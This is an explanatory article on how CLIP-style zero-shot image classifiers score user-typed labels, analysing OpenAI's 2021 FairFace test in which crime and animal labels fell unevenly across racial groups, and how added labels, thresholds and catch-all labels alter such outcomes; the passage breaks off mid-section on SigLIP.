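# User-supplied labels in zero-shot image classifiers such as CLIP

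## How CLIP sorts pictures with labels typed in by the user

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for pictures and one for text, that OpenAI released in January 2021. Together they measure how well a piece of text fits a picture. Their most direct use is zero-shot classification, which means sorting pictures into categories for which the model received no labelled training examples. The user types in categories, in any words, and CLIP picks the one that fits each picture best. The list of typed texts is called the label set, or vocabulary.

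The user, not OpenAI, writes the list of labels. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) mention a user who wants to pick out cats and another who wants to find shoplifters in pictures from a department store. They think AI may be unfit for the second task. The results are worse when the list includes insulting labels. In OpenAI's 2021 test, CLIP assigned 4.9% of 10,000 photographs of faces to "animal" or the name of an ape.

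People still use the 2021 models heavily. Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models, lists 28.8 million downloads for one of them. Newer families of the same general design include Meta's MetaCLIP 2 and the Google models that *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes. The picture half of such a model can also serve as the input stage of a chat model that handles images. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks several versions of MetaCLIP 2 in that role.

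### A list that the developer fixes

A conventional image classifier has a fixed number of outputs. Its last layer holds one row of numbers, called weights, for each category, and training adjusts those rows using labelled pictures. These pictures are expensive to produce. More than 25,000 workers annotated 14 million images in 22,000 categories for ImageNet, the dataset behind much of this work, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model. A classifier trained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet categories can output only those 1,000. To add another category, someone has to collect pictures of it, add an output and train the classifier again.

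One advantage of this rigidity is that somebody can read the whole list. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, did so for the 2,832 categories of people in the full ImageNet. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 of them as unsafe, some as slurs and others as "sensitive", such as religions. Crowd workers then rated how easily each of the other 1,239 brought a picture to mind, and only 158 scored 4 or more out of 5. The vetting was imperfect, and Yang and colleagues concede that offensiveness is subjective and keeps changing. They planned to let the public report further categories, which they considered feasible because so few remained.

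Only three of the usual 1,000 ImageNet categories are kinds of person: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A classifier limited to those 1,000 categories will mislabel many photographs, but it cannot label anyone a criminal.

### How CLIP learns which text goes with which picture

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the web, each paired with its accompanying text. They searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each word or phrase. They describe the pairs as unfiltered and uncurated, and say that CLIP models learn many social biases as a result.

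Each of the two networks is an encoder, which turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the picture or text. The software scales every embedding to the same length, so that only its direction matters. Cosine similarity then measures how closely a picture's embedding and a text's embedding align. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

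At the start of training the directions mean nothing. The training program takes 32,768 pictures with their texts and crosses every picture with every text, which makes slightly more than a billion combinations, of which 32,768 are real. It then adjusts both encoders so that the cosine similarity of the real combinations rises and that of all the others falls. This is the contrastive objective. Written out for picture number k, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

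−log( e^(t·s(k,k)) / Σⱼ e^(t·s(k,j)) )

where s(k,j) is the cosine similarity between picture k and text j, the sum runs over all 32,768 texts, and t is a scale that the model learns along the way. The program computes the same thing from the side of each text, over all the pictures, and averages the two.

Radford and colleagues chose the contrastive objective because it took less compute to train. Their first network predicted captions word by word. A simpler network that predicted which words occur in a caption, regardless of order, learned to recognise ImageNet categories three times faster, and switching to the contrastive objective made learning another four times faster.

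*Generative Models* (2026), a textbook-style account, describes CLIP's training signal as relying only on which text is paired with which picture. The objective does not test whether a caption is true, so a false or cruel caption still counts as the right answer for its picture.

### From similarities to a top label

To classify a picture, the user's software first puts each label into a template chosen by the user, typically "A photo of a {label}." CLIP was trained on web captions, which seldom consist of one word, so the template makes a label more like the training text. Radford and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%. They also adapted the template to the task to clarify ambiguous labels. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" is a breed of dog, but the text encoder could just as easily place the word near athletes, so they added "a type of pet".

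The text encoder turns each completed template into an embedding. These embeddings take the place of the last layer in a conventional classifier, one row of weights per category, except that a few typed words have produced each row without any labelled pictures. The image encoder embeds the picture. The software computes the cosine similarity between the picture and every label, and a formula, the softmax, converts the similarities into scores:

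pᵢ = e^(100·sᵢ) / ( e^(100·s₁) + e^(100·s₂) + … + e^(100·sₙ) )

Here sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the picture and label i, and n is the number of labels. The result, pᵢ, is the softmax score of label i, its share of a total of 100%. A single-label classifier returns the label with the highest score, called the top label. The formula is the same as in training, except that the user's labels replace the 32,768 texts.

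The factor of 100 is the scale t from training. It started at about 14, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable. OpenAI's *CLIP* page on GitHub describes the model's raw outputs as cosine similarities times 100.

For example, a user might give CLIP a photograph of a man and two labels, "Latino man" and "criminal", with similarities of 0.235 and 0.240 (invented numbers). Multiplying these by 100 gives 23.5 and 24.0, whose exponentials are in the ratio 1 to e^0.5, or about 1 to 1.65. "Latino man" therefore gets 1/2.65, about 38%, and "criminal" is the top label with 1.65/2.65, about 62%.

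The invented values are of a realistic size. *CLIPScore* (2021), which uses CLIP to grade captions, reports that its tests never produced a negative similarity, and *Faster Diffusion* (2023) quotes its footnote that values generally run from roughly zero to roughly 0.4. A difference of 0.005 is about one eightieth of that range. With two labels, the score depends on the difference as follows:

| Difference in cosine similarity | Score of the higher label | Score of the lower label |
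|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.005 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.02 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Differences in similarity can be calculated from the sample scores on OpenAI's code page. In one example, "a diagram" scores 99.3% and "a dog" 0.4%, which implies a difference in similarity of about 0.055. In another, "snake" scores 65% and "turtle" 12%, a difference of under 0.02. So even answers that look confident come from small differences in similarity. The scale of 100 doesn't change which label scores highest, but it widens the gap between the percentages. With a scale of 1, the man's photograph would have scored 49.9% against 50.1%.

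The 62% depends only on the difference between the two labels' similarities to the photograph. If both similarities were 0.2 lower, at 0.035 and 0.040, the scores would still be 38% and 62%, although both texts would fit the picture very badly. The 62% is therefore not the probability that the man is a criminal, or even that the word suits the photograph. CLIP has no built-in output for "none of these", and Radford and colleagues list this restriction to the given concepts among their model's limitations.

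Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested how well low scores identify wrong answers when the correct label is missing. They ran CLIP and five similar classifiers over 50,000 ImageNet pictures twice, once with all 1,000 labels and once with the correct label deleted for each picture. CLIP was right 62% of the time in the first run and, necessarily, always wrong in the second. Low scores mostly failed to identify the wrong answers. With a cut-off that kept 95% of the correct answers, only 46% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 38%, by their counts, if every answer had been accepted. A cut-off strict enough to make 95% of the accepted answers correct kept only 3.4% of the correct ones. A user therefore cannot count on a low score as a warning that the list lacks a fitting label. ImageNet consists mostly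 of objects and animals, so the study doesn't directly measure how the classifiers handle faces.

CLIP's raw cosine similarity for a label does not depend on the other labels, but in the same experiment it separated right from wrong answers less well than the softmax score. Miller and colleagues found that adding more and more labels made results worse, and *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) traces a similar decline to label texts whose embeddings become too alike to tell apart. SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, drops the softmax and scores each label separately, so its scores need not add up to 100%. It still ranks the labels by similarity, so a user who asks for the top label still gets one.

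### "Gorilla", "criminal" and "Latino man"

Labels can go wrong on a photograph of a person in at least three ways, and each way differs in what would count as a correct result.

The label "gorilla" is harmless on most pictures and accurate on some. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) discusses the best-known harmful case, in which Google Photos tagged an image of Black people "gorillas". The harm came from pairing that tag with that image, neither of which was objectionable alone, and from a long history of likening Black people to gorillas. The paper also mentions the less notorious example of "costume" applied to a religious group's wedding clothes, and *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) mentions "boys" applied to Black men. A better model is a remedy in cases like these because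 the labels are incorrect for the pictures.

A face does not show whether a person has broken the law, so a classifier has no basis for labeling a portrait "criminal", even when the label happens to be true. Yang and colleagues raise the same doubt about "philanthropist". Their ratings also suggest that people easily overlook this problem, since "daughter" got a perfect score for bringing a picture to mind, although nothing visible makes a woman a daughter. Because stereotypes are easy to picture, "criminal" might well have scored high too.

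"Latino man", the alternative label in the worked example, looks innocent but names a sensitive attribute, as labels for religion or sexual orientation do. Yang and colleagues describe such labels as inoffensive in themselves but liable to offend when applied inappropriately. Katzman and colleagues also object that using them assumes a photograph can show which group someone belongs to, and denies people the chance to identify themselves. Higher accuracy doesn't solve these problems. Radford and colleagues, who used race labels to compare CLIP with earlier work but said they did not endorse them, warn that a company might cite good performance on underrepresented groups to justify face recognition that then affects those groups disproportionately. Leaving such labels out can also cause harm, which Katzman and colleagues call erasure. For example, a system that has tags for Christian objects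 but not "menorah" leaves Judaism out of its descriptions. They think the right choice depends on the use, and that a developer who describes pictures for blind people may give erasure more weight than a social media platform would.

### What the developer still controls

With a fixed output list, a developer can review the labels and make these choices before release, though Katzman and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify every problematic tag or pairing beforehand. Wang and colleagues, writing about systems that generate captions, say that an open-ended vocabulary makes it especially hard to anticipate all the harms. CLIP presents the same difficulty, even though it doesn't generate text.

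The person who types the labels decides which categories CLIP can choose from. The sample code in OpenAI's *clip vit large patch14*, the Hugging Face page for one of the models, offers "animals", "humans" and "landscape" for a picture of parrots, but a user could easily type "thief" and "criminal" instead. OpenAI calls the choice and wording of labels "class design". In *Evaluating CLIP*, an OpenAI study, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) write that class design matters so much for this model because "any developer can define a class and the model will provide some result". "Developer" here means anyone who builds on CLIP.

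A developer who chooses a classifier's labels can delete a bad one in advance. CLIP's users type in their own labels, so its developer can only change how strongly pictures and texts match. The audits and attempted remedies test this claim.

Suppose OpenAI retrained CLIP so that the similarity between "criminal" and every face fell by 0.02. In the worked example, that similarity would drop to 0.220, and "Latino man" would get the highest score, 82%. The change would also help with many other label sets that include an ordinary description of a person. But if the retraining lowered "thief" by 0.02 as well, and a user typed only "thief" and "criminal", the difference between the two similarities would not change. The scores would stay the same, and CLIP would still label every face as one or the other.

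## OpenAI's 2021 test of CLIP with crime and animal labels

OpenAI published a test of CLIP with offensive labels in the same paper that introduced the model. Radford and colleagues describe it there, and Agarwal and colleagues gave the same figures again later in 2021, adding that the model was ViT-L/14, one of the larger versions of CLIP. The test used 10,000 photographs of faces and a label set of 21 texts:

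- 14 labels that combined one of seven races with a gender, along the lines of "Black woman" or "Indian man"
- 3 crime-related labels: "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"
- 4 non-human labels: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"

Radford and colleagues wanted to know whether denigration (offensive or disparaging output) affected some groups more than others. They counted a photograph as misclassified only if its top label was one of the seven offensive ones, so labeling a Latino man an "Indian man" did not count.

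The label set had no plain description such as "person" or "man", so CLIP had to give each face either a label naming a race and gender or one of the insulting crime or animal labels.

### The FairFace photographs

The photographs came from FairFace, a public dataset of 108,501 pictures of faces, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) collected them because existing datasets consisted largely of White faces. They started from the US Census Bureau's racial categories, made Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces separate groups, and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few pictures of them. They also treated Latino as a race that people can judge from a face, while acknowledging that others often treat it as an ethnicity. The dataset has seven racial groups, including White and Black, and two gender groups.

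Crowd workers judged the race, gender and age of each person from the photograph, and nobody asked the people pictured how they identify. Three workers judged each face, and if two of them agreed, Kärkkäinen and Joo used their answer as the label. If all three differed, three more workers judged the face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded the picture if those three didn't agree either. They then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand the pictures where its predictions differed from the workers' labels.

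Radford and colleagues themselves call these categories reductive and say that the dataset effectively erases the groups it leaves out. *DataComp* (2023), a training-data project that later repeated the test on its own models, adds that race and gender are not fixed, since people may identify differently at different times.

Some of the racial categories are also hard for people to tell apart. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), people gave their first impression of the race of each face. They recognised Asian, Black and White faces reliably but often confused Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces. They labelled Middle Eastern faces "Indian" more often than "Middle Eastern", and called Latino faces "Latino" and "Middle Eastern" about equally often. A difference between the Indian and Middle Eastern rates in OpenAI's test, for example, is therefore less reliable than one between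 the Black and East Asian rates.

To keep White faces from dominating the dataset, Kärkkäinen and Joo stopped collecting pictures from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces from there. The pictures of different groups therefore come from different mixes of countries, and probably also differ in clothing, lighting and background.

### The results

CLIP assigned 4.9% of all the photographs (confidence interval 4.6% to 5.4%) and about 14% of the photographs of Black people (12.6% to 16.4%) to a non-human label. The table gives the rates for each group. Each photograph has only one top label, so the crime-related and non-human rates can be added to give the harmful label rate, which is the share of pictures of people that a test counts as assigned to an offensive label.

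| Group in FairFace | Crime-related labels | Non-human labels | Harmful label rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% | 30.8% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% | 30.4% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% | 32.0% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% | 21.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP assigned crime-related labels most often to White and Indian faces, at rates well above the rate for Black faces. It assigned non-human labels to Black faces almost twice as often as to Indian faces and more than two and a half times as often as to White faces. The combined rates for these three groups are nearly the same, so an audit that reported only the combined rate would have missed these differences.

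Neither paper gives confidence intervals for the crime-related rates. If each group supplied about a seventh of the 10,000 photographs, the margin of error for each group's rate is roughly two percentage points. Sampling error could easily explain the gap between White and Indian faces, but the gap between White and Black faces is much too large for that.

Picking one of the 21 labels at random would give a crime-related label 14.3% of the time and a non-human label 19% of the time. CLIP's crime-related rate was above chance for four of the seven groups, while its non-human rate was below chance for all seven, with a high of 14.4%.

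CLIP assigned crime-related labels to 16.5% of the photographs of men and 9.8% of those of women. These figures do not quite match the table's crime-related rates by race, which average 14.6% if the groups are equal in size. The gender rates produce that average only if about 70% of the photographs show men, but Kärkkäinen and Joo describe their dataset as balanced by gender. Neither OpenAI paper explains the mismatch, so small differences deserve little weight.

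CLIP assigned a crime-related label to about 18% of people aged 20 or under, the highest rate of any age group, compared with about 12% of those between 20 and 60 and none of those over 70. The youngest group also had the highest rate of non-human labels, at 14%. Because the set had no age-related labels, OpenAI then tried adding "child".

### What the 14% refers to

CLIP assigned a non-human label to about 14% of the pictures of Black people. This figure is easy to misread, partly because of how OpenAI worded it. In both papers, the 4.9% is followed by the statement that "out of these" Black images had the highest misclassification rate, about 14%. Biometric Update's *Bias found in new OpenAI computer vision model* misreported this as meaning that 14% of the misclassified pictures showed Black people.

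The mistake matters because Black people are one of seven groups of similar size, so they make up about 14% of the dataset. If they also made up 14% of the misclassified pictures, there would be no disparity. If the groups are equal in size, the rates in the table imply that about 41% of the pictures given non-human labels showed Black people.

The 14% covers only "animal" and the three ape labels, though it can also be misread as including the crime-related labels. For Black faces, the rate was 16.4% for the crime-related labels and 30.8% for all seven offensive labels together.

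### Why White faces might have had the highest crime-related rate

The top label depends on how all the labels compare, so CLIP can assign crime-related labels to a group's photographs at a high rate either because those labels fit unusually well or because the ordinary labels fit unusually badly.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "criminal" has a similarity of 0.240 to both a photograph of a White man and a photograph of a Black man. "White man" has a similarity of 0.235 to the first photograph, and "Black man" has a similarity of 0.260 to the second. CLIP would label only the White man a criminal, even though "criminal" is equally similar to both photographs.

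Something like this may have happened in OpenAI's test, but that is an inference from other experiments, because neither paper reports the similarities. In a separate task, Radford and colleagues had CLIP classify FairFace pictures by race. It correctly classified 58.3% of White faces, compared with 91.3% of all other faces.

The 91.3% probably measures only whether CLIP could tell White from non-White faces, although Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, take it to mean that CLIP identified each face's particular group. *DataComp* scored race in this two-way manner to match earlier results. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) reports 64.2% accuracy for zero-shot CLIP when it has to name the right one of the seven groups, whereas 58.3% and 91.3% would average out to about 87%. On a two-way score, a Latino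 face labelled "Indian" counts as correct. If CLIP was choosing from seven race labels, there were six wrong answers for a White face and only one for any other face, so the scoring would account for part of the gap between the two figures.

For the same task, Radford and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image embeddings, using FairFace's own labels. It was right for 93.4% of White faces and 92.8% of the others. The embeddings evidently contain the information needed to distinguish White faces from others, but the zero-shot version matched those faces poorly with the text "White".

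Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) measured this more directly in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*. Linguists call a category "marked" when the language adds something to name it, as "lioness" adds a suffix to "lion". To test which races CLIP marks, Wolfe and Caliskan used a smaller version of the model, ViT-B/32, to compare each of 86,744 FairFace pictures with the text "a photo of a person" and seven texts that also named a race. The text without a race had the highest similarity for 47.9% of White faces, under 17% of Middle Eastern faces, and 5% or less of faces in each of the other five groups. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) later reported that "person" had a higher similarity than "white person" for 51%, 54% and 33% of White faces in three datasets.

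The study by Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan suggests how this happens. They blended photographs of people who identified as Black, Asian or Latino into photographs of people who identified as White, in steps of 5%. In the series from Black to White men, the average similarity to the "Black" label changed with the blend, but the average similarity to the "White" label hardly changed and was almost the same as the similarity to "person". A White face therefore raises the score of the "White" label much less than a Black face raises the score of the "Black" label, so a crime label can more easily outscore "White".

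This explanation fits most of the table. "Person" came first most often for White faces and second most often for Middle Eastern faces, which had the third-highest crime-related rate. East Asian and Southeast Asian faces, for which "person" almost never came first, had the lowest rates. Indian faces are the clear exception. "Person" came first for fewer than 1.5% of them, so labels naming a race seem to fit them well, yet 24.4% received a crime-related label. Another factor must explain this, perhaps a closer match between those photographs and the crime words themselves. The comparison is also rough because it spans two versions of CLIP and two label sets.

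The wording of the label "suspicious person" may have increased the share of White faces to which CLIP gave a crime-related label. If the 14 ordinary labels all ended in "man" or "woman", this was the only label that contained "person", a word that CLIP readily matches with White faces. Separate counts for the three crime-related labels would help to test this idea, but OpenAI published only their total.

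*What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) gives some reason to doubt that a plain label would have solved the problem. It tested ViT-L/14 with "man", "woman" and "person", the same three words preceded by "honest", and OpenAI's three crime-related labels. A crime-related label ranked first for 28.6% of 1,352 people cropped from everyday photographs and for 57.9% of 1,000 computer-generated faces. The pictures and labels differ from OpenAI's, and the paper gives no rates by race. But the result shows that plain labels can rank below crime-related ones quite often, and the same would be expected of "White man" if it works much like "man".

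If the explanation is right, the lower crime-related rate for Black faces does not show that CLIP associates them less with crime than it does White faces, because a crime word may have needed a higher score to outrank the "Black" labels. The explanation also makes the non-human rate for Black faces look worse. Weak "White" labels should have led to more animal labels as well as more crime labels, but only 5.5% of White faces received a non-human label. For one Black face in seven, "animal" or the name of an ape scored higher than labels that otherwise seem to fit Black faces well.

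Because OpenAI released the model, anyone could check the explanation by comparing the similarities of the crime words across groups, without the other labels.

### Limits of the test

OpenAI's test shows how CLIP classifies people when someone has put insults in the list of labels. It did not measure how often users supply such lists, and some users, such as a shop sorting its product photographs, never would. The 4.9% is therefore not an estimate of how often CLIP labels people as animals in practice.

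The published figures also leave out details that affect how serious the result is. "Animal" and "gorilla" count equally, despite the racist history of the second, and the papers do not show how the 14.4% divides between them. They also do not break the offensive labels down by race and gender together, so readers cannot tell whether the high rate for White faces comes mainly from White men. Agarwal and colleagues do not give the exact wording of the 14 ordinary labels or any template placed around them, so anyone repeating the test has to guess these details.

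Radford and colleagues also measured how accurately zero-shot CLIP identified gender in each racial group. It was right at least 95.9% of the time in every group, and slightly more often for Black faces than for White ones. A developer who had checked only those scores would have had no reason to suspect what the test showed, that CLIP gave some faces non-human labels.

Radford and colleagues call their tests of bias initial and limited in scope, and say that models like CLIP need analysis in the specific settings where people use them. Both papers describe the experiments as "not comprehensive" and meant to prompt further inquiry. They also raise the question of whether software should classify people in such ways from pictures of their faces at all. They warn that the results can change with the categories a user includes and the words used to describe them.

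## How adding a label or moving a threshold changes the result

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the FairFace test with "child" added to the original 21 labels. The table gives the harmful label rate for each age group.

| Age | Original 21 labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
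| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Adding the label "child" cut the rate by about nine tenths for children under 10. It cut the rate only by half for those aged 10 to 19, probably because "child" describes a 17-year-old boy less well than a 7-year-old. The rate for adults hardly changed.

Adding "child" to the list reduced the total number of offensive labels CLIP assigned, but it also reversed the gap between infants and people in their fifties. With the original labels, the rate of offensive labels was 11 percentage points higher for infants. After "child" was added, it was 16 points higher for people in their fifties.

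The table counts "child" as harmless even when CLIP applies it to an adult. CLIP must have switched about 1% of the people over 70 from an offensive label to "child", since adding "child" was the only change to the list. OpenAI did not publish how many adults CLIP switched to "child" from an ordinary label. Labelling an adult "child" can also be demeaning, as it was when a system called Black men "boys".

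### Why an inoffensive label cannot raise the count

CLIP computes the similarity between a picture and a label from those two alone, so adding another label doesn't change the existing similarities. Suppose a photograph's top label is "Indian man", and "thief" has a lower similarity. Adding "child" changes the top label only if "child" has a higher similarity than "Indian man". "Thief" cannot become the top label, because it still ranks below "Indian man".

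Adding a label can therefore move pictures from the old labels to the new one, but not from one old label to another. If the new label is inoffensive, the number of pictures with an offensive top label can only fall or stay the same, whatever the age group, race or gender. All nine rows of the table show a fall, of between 0.3 and 30.7 points. A rise in any row would have pointed to an error in the figures or some other change in the test.

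Adding an irrelevant label such as "toaster" cannot increase the number of photographs assigned to an existing label, and would rarely reduce it. By the same reasoning, adding an insult can never reduce the number of photographs given offensive labels. Deleting an insult is less effective than it looks, because each affected photograph gets the label with the next highest similarity. If a user deletes "thief", the next label may be "criminal".

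The guarantee covers offensive labels but not accuracy. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* measured how extra labels affect accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 categories. With only the five insect categories as labels, a smaller version of CLIP classified 81.2% of the insect pictures correctly. Adding the other 95 categories reduced this to 57.0%. Accuracy on flower pictures barely fell. Adding three deliberately chosen words was enough to reduce accuracy severely. An added label that was assigned to nearly every picture would bring the harmful label rate close to zero but make the classifier useless, so an audit needs to report both that rate and accuracy.

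### The link to "criminal" remains

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a photograph of a man had a similarity of 0.235 to "Latino man" and 0.240 to "criminal". Suppose he looks young and the user adds the label "child", which has a similarity of 0.250. Multiplying the similarities by 100 gives 23.5, 24.0 and 25.0, and their exponentials are in the ratio 1 to 1.65 to 4.48. Dividing each term of the ratio by the total, 7.13, gives the new scores.

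| Label | Similarity | Score with two labels | Score with three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Latino man" | 0.235 | 38% | 14% |
| "criminal" | 0.240 | 62% | 23% |
| "child" | 0.250 | – | 63% |

The top label is now harmless. But "criminal" still scores 1.65 times as high as "Latino man", because the new label only increases the total that the softmax formula divides both by.

The similarity between the man's face and "criminal" is still 0.240. Another user who types only the original two labels will get the original answer. Searching a photo collection for "criminal" compares every picture with that one text, so adding "child" to a classifier's list doesn't move this man down the search results.

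Rewording a label has no such guarantee, since it amounts to deleting one label and adding another. Suppose "Latino man" had a similarity of 0.245 to the photograph and ranked just above "criminal". If the user changed it to "Latino person" and the similarity fell to 0.235, "criminal" would become the top label, even though both wordings are inoffensive. A new template, such as "a portrait of a {label}", rewords every label at once. Agarwal and colleagues publish no test of alternative wordings.

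### Photographs of members of Congress

A classifier can also give a picture every label whose score exceeds a threshold. Agarwal and colleagues used CLIP this way to look for biases that don't show in the top label, though they acknowledge that its designers did not intend this use. They gave it photographs of members of the US Congress, with 300 occupations as labels, and compared thresholds of 4% and 0.5% on the softmax score.

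At a threshold of 4%, the highest-scoring labels for both men and women included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. The label set contained correct answers for everyone pictured, and CLIP generally ranked them above the stereotyped labels.

If 100% were split evenly over 300 labels, each would get 0.33%. A label at 0.5% therefore has one and a half times an even share, while a label at 4% has twelve times. The two thresholds are only about 0.02 apart in cosine similarity. "Mobster" at 0.5% is thus a weak match compared with the leading labels, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the labels were of lower quality at that threshold. They don't report how many men received "mobster" or "prisoner", so readers can't tell from the paper whether either label was common.

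A threshold that works for one list of labels may not work for another. With the 21 labels of the FairFace test, an even split gives each label 4.8%, so a threshold of 4% would let through some labels that scored below average. Leaving out labels that fit the image can also push a wrong label over the threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman" together receive 80% of the total for a photograph and "mobster" receives 0.8%. If a user leaves out the three correct labels, the remaining ones share the full 100%, and each of their scores becomes five times as large. "Mobster" then reaches the 4% threshold, although only the list of labels has changed.

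Agarwal and colleagues tried a second list, which combined all the labels that three commercial services (Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Azure Computer Vision) had returned for the same photographs. CLIP disproportionately attached labels about hair and appearance, such as "brown hair" and "blonde", to women, and some high-status occupations, such as "executive" and "doctor", to men. The only four occupations it attached more often to women were "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge".

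With the second list, lowering the threshold from 4% to 0.5% led CLIP to apply "executive" and "military person" to both genders, though it had not applied them to women at 4%. The labels most typical of men shifted to clothing, such as "suit" and "tie", while words describing women's appearance remained uncommon for men. The lower threshold thus made some occupations look less tied to gender, whereas with the first list it had exposed stereotypes, so an audit that used a single threshold would have missed part of this pattern.

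### Catch-all labels

Neither adding the label "child" nor setting a softmax threshold lets a user reliably get CLIP to reject every label. With two labels, for instance, at least one always scores 50% or more. A user can try to make rejection possible by adding a catch-all label such as "person" or "something else".

The argument above shows that adding "person" can never raise the number of offensive labels. But it may not help all groups equally, because *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* found that plain "person" ranks much better against race labels on White faces than on Black or Asian ones. If "gorilla" outranks "Black man" on a photograph, and "Black man" outranks "person", then adding "person" changes nothing. On a White face that CLIP has labelled "criminal", "person" has a better chance of ranking first. Adding it could therefore remove many crime-related labels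 from White faces and leave most non-human labels on Black faces. This prediction is drawn from separate experiments, and repeating OpenAI's test with "person" added would settle it.

Broad words also make weaker labels more generally, as Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found on ImageNet in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*. They added 820 broader categories to the usual 1,000, so that a picture of a leopard also counted as "feline" and "animal". They then scored each broad category in two ways, by using its own name as the label and by taking the highest score among the specific categories within it. For the larger CLIP model they tested, average precision (a measure, out of 100, of how well the scores rank the right pictures above the wrong ones) was 34 with the broad names and 72 with the specific ones. Xu and colleagues link the difference to web captions,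 which mostly use fairly specific words. This suggests that ordinary but specific labels, such as "student" or "grandmother", would compete with insults better than "person" does, though the study did not test insults.

Adding a negated version of the label does not work well either. *Rethinking Prompting Strategies for Multi-Label Recognition with Partial Annotations* (2024) compared texts about 80 kinds of everyday object and found that negations such as "Not a photo of a dog" were almost as close to "Photo of a dog" as paraphrases such as "Picture of a dog". *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) likewise calls the contrast between "a dress" and "not a dress" ineffective. CLIP therefore probably represents the labels "criminal" and "not a criminal" in much the same way.

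Miller and colleagues added 2,500 random strings, such as "braxl", to the ImageNet labels as catch-alls and treated a picture as unknown if one of the strings scored highest. When the correct label was missing, this caught about 30% of CLIP's 50,000 wrong answers. When the correct label was present, it cut accuracy from 62.1% to 57.3%. In some of the models they tested, the strings caught mainly errors with low scores, which a threshold would also have caught.

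A real word added to catch unknown pictures can outscore a correct label. In an example from *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025), a photograph of a beach had a similarity of 0.275 to "beach" and 0.315 to the catch-all word "costa rica", although the picture was not from Costa Rica. With only those two labels, "costa rica" would have scored 98%. *NegRefine* used a language model to remove proper names and subcategories from the catch-all words, and changed the scoring to allow for pictures that several labels fit. At a setting that kept 95% of the pictures in the wanted categories, the method still accepted 30% of the pictures outside them, compared with 34% for the best earlier method.

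### Thresholds on raw similarity

A system can also ignore the softmax score and return a label only if its cosine similarity exceeds a fixed value. In the example with the young man, a cut-off of 0.245 would reject "criminal", whose similarity is 0.240, whatever other labels were in the list. If the user typed only "thief" and "criminal", and both fell below the cut-off, the system would return no label.

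The cut-off is hard to place because any value low enough to accept the correct label "beach" at 0.275 would also accept "costa rica" at 0.315. In the ImageNet test by Miller and colleagues, when the cut-off was set so that 95% of accepted answers were correct, using CLIP's raw similarity kept only 0.1% of the correct answers, compared with 3.4% for the softmax score.

More recent models need separate cut-offs because their similarity scores are on different scales. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) set one for each of 37 models, including versions of SigLIP 2. They took 2,000 reference pictures of handwritten digits, pets and common objects, and found each picture's highest similarity to any of 553 phrases. They chose the cut-off so that only about 5% of such pictures would match any phrase. They then checked whether pictures collected for a particular phrase were similar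 enough to that phrase to pass the cut-off.

The best model recognised 79.8% of the pictures and the worst 1.3%. Models released in 2025 did slightly worse on average than those from 2024. Luo and colleagues deliberately chose pictures that differ from common categories, so everyday labels would probably do better. But a strict cut-off made even the best model miss about a fifth of the intended matches. The study also provides little evidence about insults applied to faces. A cut-off keeps the label "criminal" off someone's photo only if the model gives the label and photo a low similarity score, and a strong stereotype could make that score high.

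### Scoring each label separately

SigLIP learns to judge each combination of a picture and a text by itself. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the softmax in training with a sigmoid, a formula that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(t·s + b) )

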